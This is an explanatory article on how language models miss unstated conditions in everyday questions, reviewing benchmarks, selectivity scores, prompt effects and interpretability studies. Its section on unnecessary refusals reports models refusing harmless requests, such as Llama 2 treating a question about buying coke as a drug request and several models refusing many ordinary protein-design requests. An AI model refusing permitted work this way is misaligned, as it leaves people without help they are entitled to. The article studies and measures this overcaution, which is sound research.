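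The source problem here is the everyday question of whether to walk or drive somewhere, and walking is usually a sensible answer if the place is close. In the car wash question, the deciding condition is that the car must make the trip too, which the question never says. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), which introduced the SaliTrap test, calls this kind of error salience bias because the stated distance distracts the model from the unstated requirement.

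### Why a correct answer is ambiguous

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich had each model choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single attempt, 42 of the 53 wrongly chose walking. When he ran each model ten more times, only five chose driving every time (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4), and 33 never did. A polling company gave 10,000 people the same choice, and 71.5% chose driving.

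Some of the correct answers came with strange reasons. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, first answered correctly that the person should drive, but its reason had nothing to do with where the car was. It argued that walking burns calories, and producing food to replace them causes pollution. In the next ten runs it made the same argument but concluded each time that the person should walk.

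A model that answers only "drive" may have inferred that the car must be at the car wash. Or it may favour driving by default, or have learned the answer to this particular question after it became famous. One test is to ask about a similar trip that doesn't require the car, such as collecting a gift card from the counter. A model that favours driving by default will still answer "drive".

### Selectivity

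Li and colleagues turned this idea into a measure. They write each question in two versions, an active one in which the hidden condition applies and a removed one in which it doesn't. The constrained action is the one that the condition makes necessary, such as driving to the car wash. If p(A) is how often a model chooses that action in the active version, and p(R) is how often it does so in the removed version, its selectivity is

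S = p(A) − p(R).

A model that gives the same answer to both versions scores 0, and one that drives only when the car is needed scores 1.

On the researchers' most carefully built test, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the constrained action every time the condition applied, so p(A) was 1.00. It would have scored perfectly on a test with only those questions. But it also chose the constrained action 18% of the time when the condition was absent, so its selectivity was about 0.82.

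The measure combines two errors. *Under-activation* is failing to choose the constrained action when the condition applies, such as recommending that someone walk to a car wash to wash their car. *Over-activation* is choosing that action when the condition doesn't apply. Over-activation is usually less serious, because someone who drives 50 metres for a gift card still gets the card, while someone who walks to the car wash can't wash the car. It matters here mainly because it shows that the model's answer doesn't depend on the condition as it should.

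### Changing the distance

Li and colleagues varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres to see how models weigh it against the purpose of the trip. They used seven models with openly available weights, which let them measure the probability of each answer directly. Their score is the natural logarithm of the probability of "walk" minus the natural logarithm of the probability of "drive", so a positive score favours walking. For comparison, they asked about going out for coffee, where the distance should decide the answer.

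A model that fully took the condition into account would favour driving to the car wash at every distance, so its score would stay roughly level. None of the seven models did this. Their preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way for the car wash as for coffee, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97, although the whole curve for the car wash was shifted towards driving.

At 10 metres, for instance, Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash. It therefore gave walking about 4,400 times the probability of driving for coffee, and still about 130 times for the car wash. Among the distances tested, driving first became more probable than walking at 5 kilometres for coffee and 2 kilometres for the car wash.

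At 100 metres, six of the seven models favoured walking to the car wash in all six wordings of the question. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, favoured driving in all six, even at 10 metres. Its score still changed with distance, much as it did for the coffee question (a correlation of 0.92), but the purpose of the trip shifted its scores far enough towards driving to give the right answer.

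The results were similar for trips to a petrol station and a tyre shop. Other conditions had more influence. When a cheaper business didn't offer the service the person needed, five of six models chose the right business at every price. When the person had bought something too heavy to carry, four of six chose correctly at every distance. So a hidden condition can determine a model's choice even if the strength of its preference still varies with an irrelevant cue.

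Li and colleagues also replaced either the phrase about distance or the phrase about purpose to see which mattered more. Replacing the distance phrase usually had the larger effect, but the size of the effect depended so much on the new wording that they treat the result as only a rough ranking.

In all of these experiments, the researchers started the reply with the word "Final" and measured which answer would come next, so the models could not write out any reasoning first. The curves therefore show the models' initial inclination, which might change in a longer answer.

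### Five kinds of hidden condition

The researchers next tested 14 models on 500 everyday questions, collecting ten written answers to each. The set is called the Heuristic Override Benchmark, or HOB. It includes 142 basic questions with a hidden condition, which fall into five groups:

| Hidden condition | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Something must be at the destination | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
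| The method can't do the job | A person can't carry a sofa on foot | 91.0% |
| A precondition fails | The car has a flat tyre | 93.3% |
| The business doesn't offer the service | A petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% |
| A step or time limit gets in the way | The shop has closed | 81.7% |

Conditions like the one in the car wash question were clearly the hardest. One possible reason is that nothing in that question looks like an obstacle, while mentioning a sofa or a flat tyre immediately suggests one.

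The models also did better when the misleading cue was weaker. On 19 scenarios tested at three cue strengths, average accuracy rose from 70.0% with a strong cue to 76.1% with a medium one and 84.3% with a weak one. In one car wash scenario, the strong cue was a distance of 50 metres and the weak one was about two miles. The increase fits the distance curves, but a model can get the two-mile version right without taking the car into account.

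Written answers sometimes differed sharply from first inclinations. Qwen3.5-27B had favoured walking in every wording of the car wash question, yet it answered 78.3% of HOB's questions of that type correctly. GPT-OSS-120B had favoured driving in every wording but answered only 31.7% correctly. The two tests use different questions, so the difference can't be attributed to writing alone. The results do show that one question is a poor guide to how well a model handles a whole type of condition.

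HOB also has 141 rewritten questions without the condition. Average accuracy on these was 73.9%, compared with 84.2% on the basic questions. But the rewrites often changed much more than the condition. They differed from the originals by an average of ten words in length, and any of these changes might have affected a model's answer. Li and colleagues therefore used HOB to show how widespread the failure is and built a smaller test to measure selectivity.

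### A more careful test

The smaller test, CORE-100, contains 100 scenarios. Each has an active version and a removed version, which differ by a single factual change and by no more than two words in length. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least four of five human raters preferred the constrained action in the active version and the other action in the removed version. They also varied which option came first.

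Ten models answered each version seven times in July 2026. The table gives their results and those of the human raters.

| | p(A) | p(R) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 |
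| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.652 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 |

Nine of the ten models were less selective than the raters. Scoring both versions changed the models' ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 was best on the active questions but fourth in selectivity. GPT-5.4 did better than Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B on the active questions, but was less selective than either because it often chose the constrained action when nothing required it.

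The comparison overstates the raters' accuracy because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the scenarios, so any scenario that divided the raters was likely to be dropped. A fresh group of people would probably score somewhat lower, and the best few models might match them. The raters also chose the constrained action in about 10% of the versions with the condition removed, so some of the models' over-activation may be an ordinary difference in preference.

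Claude Opus 4.6's errors were consistent. It usually switched its answer between versions in 81 of the scenarios, but in the other 19 it usually chose the constrained action in both. Asking it the same question again would rarely have exposed these errors, just as repeating questions did not expose errors on the medical test M-ARC.

Conditions of the car wash type again caused the most under-activation. The models chose the constrained action in 73% of these cases, compared with 92% to nearly 100% for the other types. GPT-5.4 did so in 47% and Llama 4 Scout in 28%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so every time. Over-activation was similar across types, at 19% to 28%.

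Stating the hidden condition helped the models that had missed it. Compared with a control clause of similar length and form, a clause that stated the condition raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 percentage points, GPT-OSS-120B's by 12 and Qwen3-32B's by 11. These models could use the condition once they had it, so their main difficulty was inferring it. The test doesn't cover models released later in 2026, which may do better.

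### Prompts that seem to fix the problem

If a model fails because it doesn't infer the condition, instructions to think about the goal might help. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) took such instructions from STAR, a framework that job applicants use to organise their answers into situation, task, action and result. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times with each of six prompt setups. With no instructions, it never chose driving. With a short description of its role and the STAR framework, it chose driving 17 times. Adding details about the user and their car raised this to 19, and adding further background raised it to 20.

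The details alone helped much less. When the prompt said that the user's car was parked in the driveway but left out the framework, the model chose driving only six times. In all 17 correct answers with the basic framework, what the model wrote under "task" was mainly about the car, and in the three wrong ones it was about the person. Writing down the goal may have helped by putting the hidden condition into the text from which the model produced its answer.

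The improvement depended heavily on the rest of the prompt. A second study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the short STAR prompt, the model chose driving in all 100 trials of a follow-up test. When the same framework was included in a commercial interview coach's prompt of more than 60 lines, the model chose driving in none of 20 trials with one user profile and six of 20 with another.

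Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encouraged the model to give its conclusion first. One reply recommended walking and then correctly explained that the car had to be there. Jo's explanation is plausible, but the two prompts differed in many other ways, and the study didn't test the order of reasoning and conclusion separately. It also had no condition without STAR, so Sonnet 4.6 might have answered correctly without it.

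Neither study included a version in which the car wasn't needed, so a prompt that simply made the model favour driving would have looked like a complete fix.

Li and colleagues tested similar prompts on both versions of the CORE-100 questions. The prompts told four models to think step by step, to list the conditions the goal required, or to break the goal into steps and resources. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and prompt gave a statistically reliable gain in selectivity after correction for the number of tests. In that case, telling DeepSeek R1 to break down the goal raised its selectivity by 0.04. The estimated change in selectivity was negative for six of the 12 combinations.

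A test that uses only the active questions can miss the harm a prompt does. Prompting GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions left its accuracy on those questions almost unchanged but raised its over-activation by about five percentage points. Li and colleagues separately analysed a fourth prompt, which told models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable. It raised DeepSeek R1's over-activation by 31 points and cut its selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53, while barely changing its accuracy on the active questions.

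An overall score can mislead even when a test includes both versions. On HOB, listing the conditions raised the share of questions that Llama 4 Scout answered correctly all ten times from 51.2% to 57.8%. But on the questions with a hidden condition, which the prompt was supposed to help with, the score fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. The overall improvement came from questions where the researchers had removed the condition, on which the score rose from 28.4% to 58.2%.

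These results don't refute Jo's. Li and colleagues didn't test the STAR framework, and the models they gave the prompts to already did well on most active questions, so they had less room to improve than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which started from zero. On HOB, listing the conditions also helped GPT-5.4 on both kinds of question, and the researchers can't say why that gain disappeared on CORE-100. The prompts may help some models with some questions, but a higher score on questions that all require the constrained action isn't enough to show that a model has become better at telling when the action is required.

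### When the grader makes the same mistake

Many studies use a language model to grade answers, and a grader can also apply a condition where it doesn't belong. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers to CORE-100 questions. Each answer was a choice between two options, so a simple program could already tell which answers were right.

When the grader received only the question, the correct answer and the model's response, it agreed with the program every time. The researchers then gave it a description of the scenario that included the hidden condition, such as the fact that a drive-through requires a vehicle. They used this description for both versions, although the condition held in only one. The grader still agreed with the program on all 360 answers to versions where the condition held, but on only 25 of 120 answers to versions where it had been removed. In that second group,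 it marked 95 of the 96 correct answers wrong.

The grader had effectively received the wrong instructions for those questions, so this isn't evidence that it would make the mistake unprompted, but it does show that a reasonable-looking grading method can create the appearance of over-activation. HOB's grader received a note when the researchers removed a condition, but human graders still agreed with it less on those questions (75% to 87%) than on the others (89% to 97%), so HOB's scores for those questions are less certain.

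### Unnecessary refusals

Safety training can produce the same two errors. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse a harmless one because it contains similar words. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for this with 250 safe questions and 200 unsafe ones, made by changing the safe ones as little as possible. The target is the deciding condition in a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. If the target is a person, the question becomes unsafe, although it keeps the surface feature, the word "kill".

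Early results varied widely between models. Meta's Llama 2, with its original instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. It treated a question about where to buy a can of coke as a request for illegal drugs. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. A small model from Mistral refused almost none of the safe questions but also complied with the most unsafe ones. When Röttger and colleagues gave it safety instructions, it became safer but fully refused 9.6% of the safe questions. They attribute the unnecessary refusals to models overreacting to certain words.

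Selectivity can be calculated here if refusing counts as the constrained action. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports XSTest results for a model trained to give a fixed refusal. It refused 76.0% of the unsafe questions and 9.2% of the safe ones, a selectivity of about 0.67. A low refusal rate on safe requests means little without the rate on unsafe ones. In *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 refused only 3.9% and 5.4% of safe requests, but models that refused few safe requests also tended to refuse fewer unsafe ones. Qwen2-VL refused the most requests of both kinds, including 90.85% of the unsafe ones. The models therefore differed partly in how readily they refused requests in general.

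Newer models rarely fail the older tests. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 sol, prompts from several of these tests. Jordan found that the best-known tests of unnecessary refusal were close to saturated, meaning that their scores no longer distinguished one model from another. XSTest has been public since 2023, so some of this progress may come from training on its questions or similar ones.

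Unnecessary refusals remain common in some specialised fields. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 sets of requests about designing and analysing proteins. Each set applies the same kind of task to three targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a germ that needs careful handling, and a protein that is a toxin or comes from a particularly dangerous organism. In May 2026, 19 models refused an average of 20.0% of the requests about ordinary human proteins and 41.8% of those in the most dangerous group.

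The researchers subtract the first rate from the second for each model. They call the result Youden's J, a measure from medical testing that is calculated the same way as selectivity.

| Model | Refused, ordinary protein | Refused, most dangerous group | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100.0% | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.298 |
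| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 0.234 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.013 |

Kimi K2.6 refused nearly everything and DeepSeek V3.2 almost nothing, yet both had a selectivity close to zero. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many of the ordinary requests as Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had already refused every request in the most dangerous group, so Opus 4.7 couldn't refuse any more of those.

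A high score in this table isn't necessarily the safest result, because the requests in the most dangerous group also had a legitimate research purpose, and it is debatable whether a model should refuse them all. Weidener and colleagues separately tested the models on 15 clearly harmful requests, and Grok 4.20 and all the Claude models refused every one. The matched requests differed somewhat in wording as well as target, so the comparison is less strict than CORE-100's.

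Not every unnecessary refusal is the model's mistake. Companies often use classifiers, separate programs that screen requests or answers, and a user may not be able to tell whether the model or a classifier caused a refusal. Nearly all the Claude refusals in RefusalBench came with the same stated reason, a safety policy. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that the results describe Anthropic's whole service, not just its models. For its later model Fable 5.1, Anthropic deliberately gave its cybersecurity classifiers a wider safety margin and expected them to block some harmless uses. That was a decision about which error is worse, but a classifier may still rely on surface features when it blocks a harmless use.

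Such a margin can change as classifiers improve. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes retraining a classifier to block fewer harmless biology requests. The company checked that the new version still generally responded to harmful content and allowed more harmless uses. The problem seems smaller outside such fields, since Anthropic reported that Fable 5 very rarely refused requests unnecessarily on topics such as user wellbeing and bias.

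### What a choice between two options leaves out

Most of the tests on everyday errands ask for one of two short answers, which makes scoring simple but hides differences between wrong answers. In Wunderlich's test, two different mistakes both count as "walk". Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, which was impossible because the car was still at home. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the deciding condition, saying that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash, but still chose walking.

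A forced-choice question also spells out the decision to be made. Someone planning a busy morning might just ask for the best order for a few errands, and the model would have to work out that one of them requires the car. With an open request like this, it could also ask where the car is, or recommend walking unless the person needs the car with them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their format restricts models more than ordinary requests for advice do. A model could therefore score well on CORE-100 and still overlook a condition when the request doesn't spell out the choice. It could also do better in conversation than its score suggests, if it would normally ask a question before answering.

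Many answers neither fully refuse nor fully help. Llama 2 sometimes refused to help with "killing time" at an airport and then suggested ways to pass the time. In RefusalBench, 15.8% of answers gave partial help with warnings or omissions. A researcher who needs a complete method may find such an answer no more useful than a refusal, but it counts as help if only refusals are tallied.

Even high selectivity doesn't prove that a model reasoned about the condition. Removing a condition also changes some of the words, and the model may be responding to associations with those words instead. For example, it might recommend walking to collect a gift card because people often run small errands on foot, without considering whether the car is needed. Li and colleagues kept their edits short to limit such effects, but CORE-100 has only one version of each scenario with the condition removed. Removing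 the same condition in several ways would make a model less likely to score well through word associations alone.

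## Evidence from written reasoning and internal activity

A pair of answers can show that a model's choice doesn't depend on the deciding condition, but not where the model went wrong. The model may have missed the condition, or registered it and given the usual answer anyway. A reminder should help if the model missed the condition, but may do little if the model has already written it down.

To tell these cases apart, researchers study the text a model writes while working and the model's internal activity. Often they find only a correlation, such as a pattern that is more common in failed attempts than in successful ones. The pattern may be a by-product of the failure rather than its cause. Stronger evidence comes from interventions, in which researchers change something in the text or the model and see whether the answer changes.

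### Stating the condition and then dropping it

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces the ReasoningTrap test, which contains 164 altered problems. 84 come from two sets of competition mathematics, and 80 are variations on ten well-known puzzles. One puzzle asks how to measure exactly three gallons with jugs that hold two, three, four and five gallons, and the answer is to fill the three-gallon jug.

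To count only failures that happened after a model had understood the problem, the researchers used a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to check each reasoning trace. It read the first 15 paragraphs and judged whether the model being tested had registered the condition. The main score is the share of correct answers among the traces that passed this check. If 80 of 100 traces pass and 40 of those end in the right answer, the score is 50%.

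They then compared models that answer fairly directly with counterparts that reason at length. The table gives the puzzle results, with the direct version first in each pair of figures. For Qwen3, Claude and Gemini, the two versions are the same model with its reasoning mode off and on.

| Model | Registered the condition | Correct, if registered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84.2% → 96.3% | 74.3% → 38.3% |
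| Qwen3-235B | 86.2% → 97.4% | 74.2% → 38.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 80.0% → 97.3% | 66.2% → 51.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.3% → 79.7% | 80.0% → 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.1% → 94.1% | 70.1% → 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 73.0% → 97.7% | 40.9% → 39.1% |

With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B registered the condition more often, but its accuracy when it did so was about half what it was with reasoning off. In about 59% of its attempts with reasoning on, it registered the condition and still answered wrongly, so overlooking the condition can't explain those errors.

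Reasoning at length did not always hurt performance. Gemini 2.5 Flash was almost unaffected, and on one of the mathematics sets OpenAI's o3-mini scored 49.6%, compared with 42.9% for ChatGPT-4o. The score can also miss an improvement because it covers only traces that passed the check. QwQ-32B scored slightly lower than Qwen2.5-32B, but it passed the check far more often, so more of its answers were correct overall (38%, compared with 30%).

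Two further experiments changed how long models reasoned. When Jang and colleagues cut Qwen3-32B off after 2,000 tokens, its score on one set of altered mathematics problems rose from 35% to 51%, but its score on the originals fell from 88% to 69%. Stopping early seems to have kept the model from drifting back to a familiar method, but it also cut off work that the original problems needed. Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, however, improved its score on the same altered problems from 39% to 53%, so longer reasoning alone does not explain the errors.

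The check for whether a model registered the condition is rough, because GPT-4o-mini was told to look for steps similar to the correct solution in the opening paragraphs, which is not quite the same thing. Some of the answer keys are also wrong. Among the paper's six sample mathematics problems, one key lists x = −1 as a solution to an equation, although that value makes a denominator zero. Another gives 1/36 as the smallest possible value of an expression that can equal 1/84. In a third problem, the requested smallest value doesn't exist. A model that reasons carefully loses marks on such problems, which could make long reasoning look worse than it is. The puzzles, where the drops were largest, are much easier to check by eye.

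### How far a trace returns to the old solution

Jang and colleagues also measured how much of each trace followed the old solution. They used a program that turns a passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared every paragraph of a trace with a written solution to the original problem and a written solution to the altered one. The *contamination ratio* is the share of paragraphs that are closer to the original solution:

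contamination ratio = paragraphs closer to the old solution ÷ all paragraphs

A trace with 20 paragraphs, nine of them closer to the old solution, has a ratio of 45%.

Accuracy hardly changed with the ratio up to about 40%, then fell steeply. A model can apparently try a familiar method for a while and still abandon it. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, the share of old material grew as the reasoning went on in models that reason at length, but models that answer more directly showed no consistent pattern.

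The threshold reflects a correlation, which is unsurprising because a trace heading for the old answer will contain more of the old solution. Researchers would have to insert the old material into a trace that was going well, or delete it from one that was going badly, and let the model continue to find out whether that material causes the error. The measure also compares meanings rather than methods, so a paragraph that considers the old solution in order to reject it may count as contaminated.

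Jang and colleagues found three recurring patterns in the traces, which they call interpretation overload, input distrust and partial instruction attention. In interpretation overload, a model looks for other readings of a plain statement, as one did with an altered version of Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle. In the original puzzle, each pair of rabbits produces a new pair every month once it matures, so the population follows the Fibonacci sequence. The altered version makes the first pair "permanently infertile", so the population never changes. A reasoning model dismissed this reading as trivial, decided that the rabbits were only temporarily infertile and calculated the Fibonacci sequence. A model without extended reasoning gave the right answer.

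In input distrust, a model treats a condition in the problem as a mistake. One problem included a note that it was not the Tower of Hanoi, a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs, and a model took the note for a typo. In partial instruction attention, a model follows only some of the instructions, usually the later or more prominent ones.

Suspecting a mistake is sometimes reasonable, because people do misquote famous puzzles. The researchers therefore added hints telling the model that the problem contained no typing errors and that it should follow the instructions as written. The best of three hints raised Qwen3-32B's score on one set of altered mathematics problems from 35% to 47%, still far below its 88% on the originals. The model may have failed some problems because it assumed they contained mistakes, but it often returned to the familiar method even with the hint.

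### Recognising an impossible task and doing it anyway

ReasoningTrap states its conditions outright, while *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* tested models on problems where they have to supply the condition themselves, such as that the car must be at the car wash. Its SaliTrap test, from July 2026, contains 1,145 requests for plans or calculations that cannot work. One is for the number of trips a worker needs to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, at up to eight kilograms a load. Another is for help with a plan for studying the day after tomorrow to raise the mark in an exam that is already over.

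The source problem here is an ordinary planning question, where working through the numbers is the right approach. The requests contain six numbers on average. Across the 12 models tested, models were more likely to proceed when a request contained more numbers, although those requests may also have differed in other ways.

A language model sorted the answers by whether they raised the problem and what they did next. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined the task in 54.8% of cases, and eight of the 12 models did so in fewer than 30%. These figures are weak evidence of how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because the researchers selected the items to make models fail. They rewrote requests when a model noticed the problem and kept the ones that made it fail. They used four of the 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, in this selection.

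GLM-5.1 raised the problem early and carried on regardless on 44.0% of the items, Kimi-K2 on 42.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 13.5%. The paper also reports that GLM-5.1 complied 86% of the time after recognising the problem, but that figure leaves out every case in which the model recognised the problem and declined. With those cases included, the rate is about 56% for GLM-5.1 and 17% for Claude Opus 4.7.

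Some of these answers may be good. It would be quite helpful, for example, to warn that sand will run out of a funnel and then calculate that moving it in a bucket that holds eight kilograms would take 38 trips. Such an answer could still count as compliance under the grading instructions, because it identifies the problem and then does the calculation.

The researchers next retested, in three ways, the cases in which four of the models had recognised the problem but complied. They added a hint that the task might be impossible, told the model outright that the question was a trap, or removed the task and asked only whether the underlying claim was realistic. The table shows how often the model now identified the impossibility and did not go along with it.

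| Second question | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | GLM-5.1 | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint added | 60.1% | 89.6% | 98.8% | 92.9% |
| Told of the trap | 95.5% | 90.4% | 98.9% | 92.8% |
| Claim alone | 94.1% | 91.3% | 96.5% | 90.1% |

When the researchers removed the task, the models nearly always showed the knowledge they had failed to act on in their first answers. This effect of changing the prompt supports the view that the request for a calculation kept the models from using what they knew. But the experiment covered only cases in which a model had already mentioned the problem and so was likely to have the knowledge. It doesn't show whether models also had the knowledge when they did the calculation without objecting.

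With no general instruction to check for impossible premises, GLM-5.1 did the task without objection on 27.1% of the items and declined it on 25.9%. When the researchers told it to state in one sentence whether the task was feasible before going further, these silent failures fell to 0.2%, but it declined only 43.8% of the tasks. Most of the other answers must have mentioned the problem at some point and still failed. A looser instruction to check the physical requirements first led it to decline more of the tasks, 57.4%.

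So getting a model to notice a condition is easier than getting it to act on the condition. The size of the improvement is harder to interpret, because every task in SaliTrap is impossible. A model that objected to everything would score perfectly, and without matching feasible tasks, nobody can calculate how selectively a model objects.

### Changes of approach within a trace

A model that registers a condition but then returns to a familiar method might still recover by changing strategy partway through. Reasoning models sometimes write "wait" and start again, which can look like sudden insight. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, examined more than a million traces to see whether such changes help. They trained small Qwen and Llama models to reason about mathematics, and also trained the smallest on cryptic crosswords and sliding-block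 puzzles. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each trace contained a real change of strategy.

Only about 6% of the traces did. In mathematics, the traces with a change were much less accurate:

| Model | Correct without a change | Correct with a change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 45.7% | 28.2% |

The paper also reports that the smallest model, across all three kinds of task combined, succeeded 2.6% of the time with a change and 16.4% without. These figures exaggerate the difference because most of the changes occurred in sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved anyway. In crosswords, the success rate was higher with a change (20.1%) than without (9.6%), though that difference was no longer statistically reliable after the researchers adjusted for the difficulty of individual clues.

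Harder problems might both prompt more changes of approach and produce more errors. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared attempts at the same mathematics problem, the gap for the smallest model shrank from 18 points to about eight, so difficulty explains much of it. The remaining gap doesn't show that changing approach does harm, because a model whose current approach is failing has more reason to try another.

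They also asked the model to reconsider and try again. Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. Crossword accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point. Some of the gain may come simply from having a second attempt, but the result shows that reconsidering can help, even though the changes models make unprompted usually accompany failure.

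These were ordinary problems, so familiar wording had not necessarily suggested the methods that were abandoned. Still, the results suggest that "wait, let me reconsider" is not a reliable sign that a model has escaped a mental set, just as the chess players' own reports were not a reliable record of where they were looking.

### Looking inside the model

A model's written reasoning may leave out much of what influenced its answer. The model processes each token through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents the token as a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for patterns in these numbers that correlate with right or wrong answers. They can also overwrite some activations and see whether the answer changes.

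Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, did both with analogies such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", where the answer is George Orwell. They used three open models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and kept only analogies for which the model knew both facts and couldn't guess the answer without the first pair. An error therefore meant that the model had failed either to find the relation, such as that between a book and its author, or to apply it to the second pair.

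The activations for "Jane Austen" and "1984" usually contained facts about the author and the book, whether or not the model answered correctly. The relation between the two members of a pair was much easier to find when the answer was right. This is only a correlation, but the researchers also blocked the last position in the prompt from using particular earlier words. Blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle and upper layers reduced accuracy noticeably, while blocking "Persuasion" had little effect. By those layers, the model was getting the relation from the author's name.

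The researchers then tried to repair the wrong answers. Replacing the first pair with one from an analogy that the model had solved fixed up to 38.4% of the errors. For the remaining errors, they copied the activations for the second term (here, the author's name) onto the word "as", which connects the two pairs. This fixed up to 38.1% of them, which suggests that the model had sometimes found the relation but not applied it to the new item. Both figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers report the combination of layers that worked best.

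Their experiment with stories comes closer to testing misapplication. The model read a story and chose which of two others was analogous to it. One shared the original's structure but few of its words, and the other used similar nouns but had a different structure. Gentner and colleagues set up much the same choice with their story of Karla the hawk.

Lee and colleagues measured how well the parts of two stories matched in the model's activations. For every token in one story, they found the token in the other with the most similar activations. They counted two tokens as a mutual match if each was the other's closest match. The alignment score is the number of mutual matches divided by the number of tokens in the shorter story. In one pair of analogous stories, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs".

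When the model chose correctly, the first story aligned better with the true analogy than with the lookalike, most clearly in the middle layers. When it chose wrongly, the first story aligned better with the lookalike in most layers. Matching nouns seem to have led the model to the wrong story, just as shared characters led people to recall stories with different plots. But nobody tested whether changing the alignment would change the choice, so the alignment could be a sign of the decision rather than its cause.

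### Rules and associations in German grammar

A model that relies on associations can appear to follow a rule until the associations and the rule give different answers. In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) looked for this difference in how models choose the German word for "the". The right form depends on the noun's gender and grammatical case. Three genders and four cases make 12 combinations, but there are only six forms, so unrelated combinations often share one. For instance, "der" is right for both a masculine subject and a feminine noun in the genitive, the case that shows possession.

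The researchers calculated which small change to a model's weights would make it prefer one form to another in a particular combination of gender and case. They then applied the change and measured its effect on the other combinations. If the model worked strictly by gender and case, the change should affect only that combination or others with the same gender or case. If it relied on associations with the word itself, the change should spread to any combination that used the same form.

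In one German model, a change designed to replace "der" with "die" for feminine nouns in the genitive raised the probability of "die" there by 1.85 percentage points. It also raised it by 0.66 points for masculine subjects, which differ in gender and case and share only the form "der". Changes that swapped the same two words also affected many of the same weights. The average overlap among the 1,000 most affected weights was at least 75% for every pair of words, compared with 39% for a control group of unrelated changes.

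The researchers intervened directly on the weights, but the models could still be following a rule. A model that picked the form strictly by gender and case would still need shared machinery to produce the word "der", and changing that machinery would have effects that spread in the same way. Most of the effects were also smaller than one percentage point, since the researchers kept the changes small enough to preserve the model's general ability. The largest model, with about 3 billion weights, didn't show the clearest signs of spreading in the case they examined most closely. The study makes a purely rule-based account less likely for these small models, but leaves open how much they rely on association.

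### Directions for recall and reasoning

If a model gave the stock answer to an altered puzzle because it was recalling when it should have been reasoning, researchers might be able to see this inside it. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a signal in four families of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They averaged a model's activations over questions that need reasoning, such as arithmetic problems, and over questions that need recall, such as the name of a capital city. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction in the space of possible activations:

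direction = average for reasoning questions − average for recall questions

A new question's position along this direction indicates which group it resembles more. In Llama 3 8B, these positions closely followed GPT-4o's ratings of how much reasoning each question needed (a rank correlation of 0.84). Programming tasks, which need both reasoning and recall, fell near the middle.

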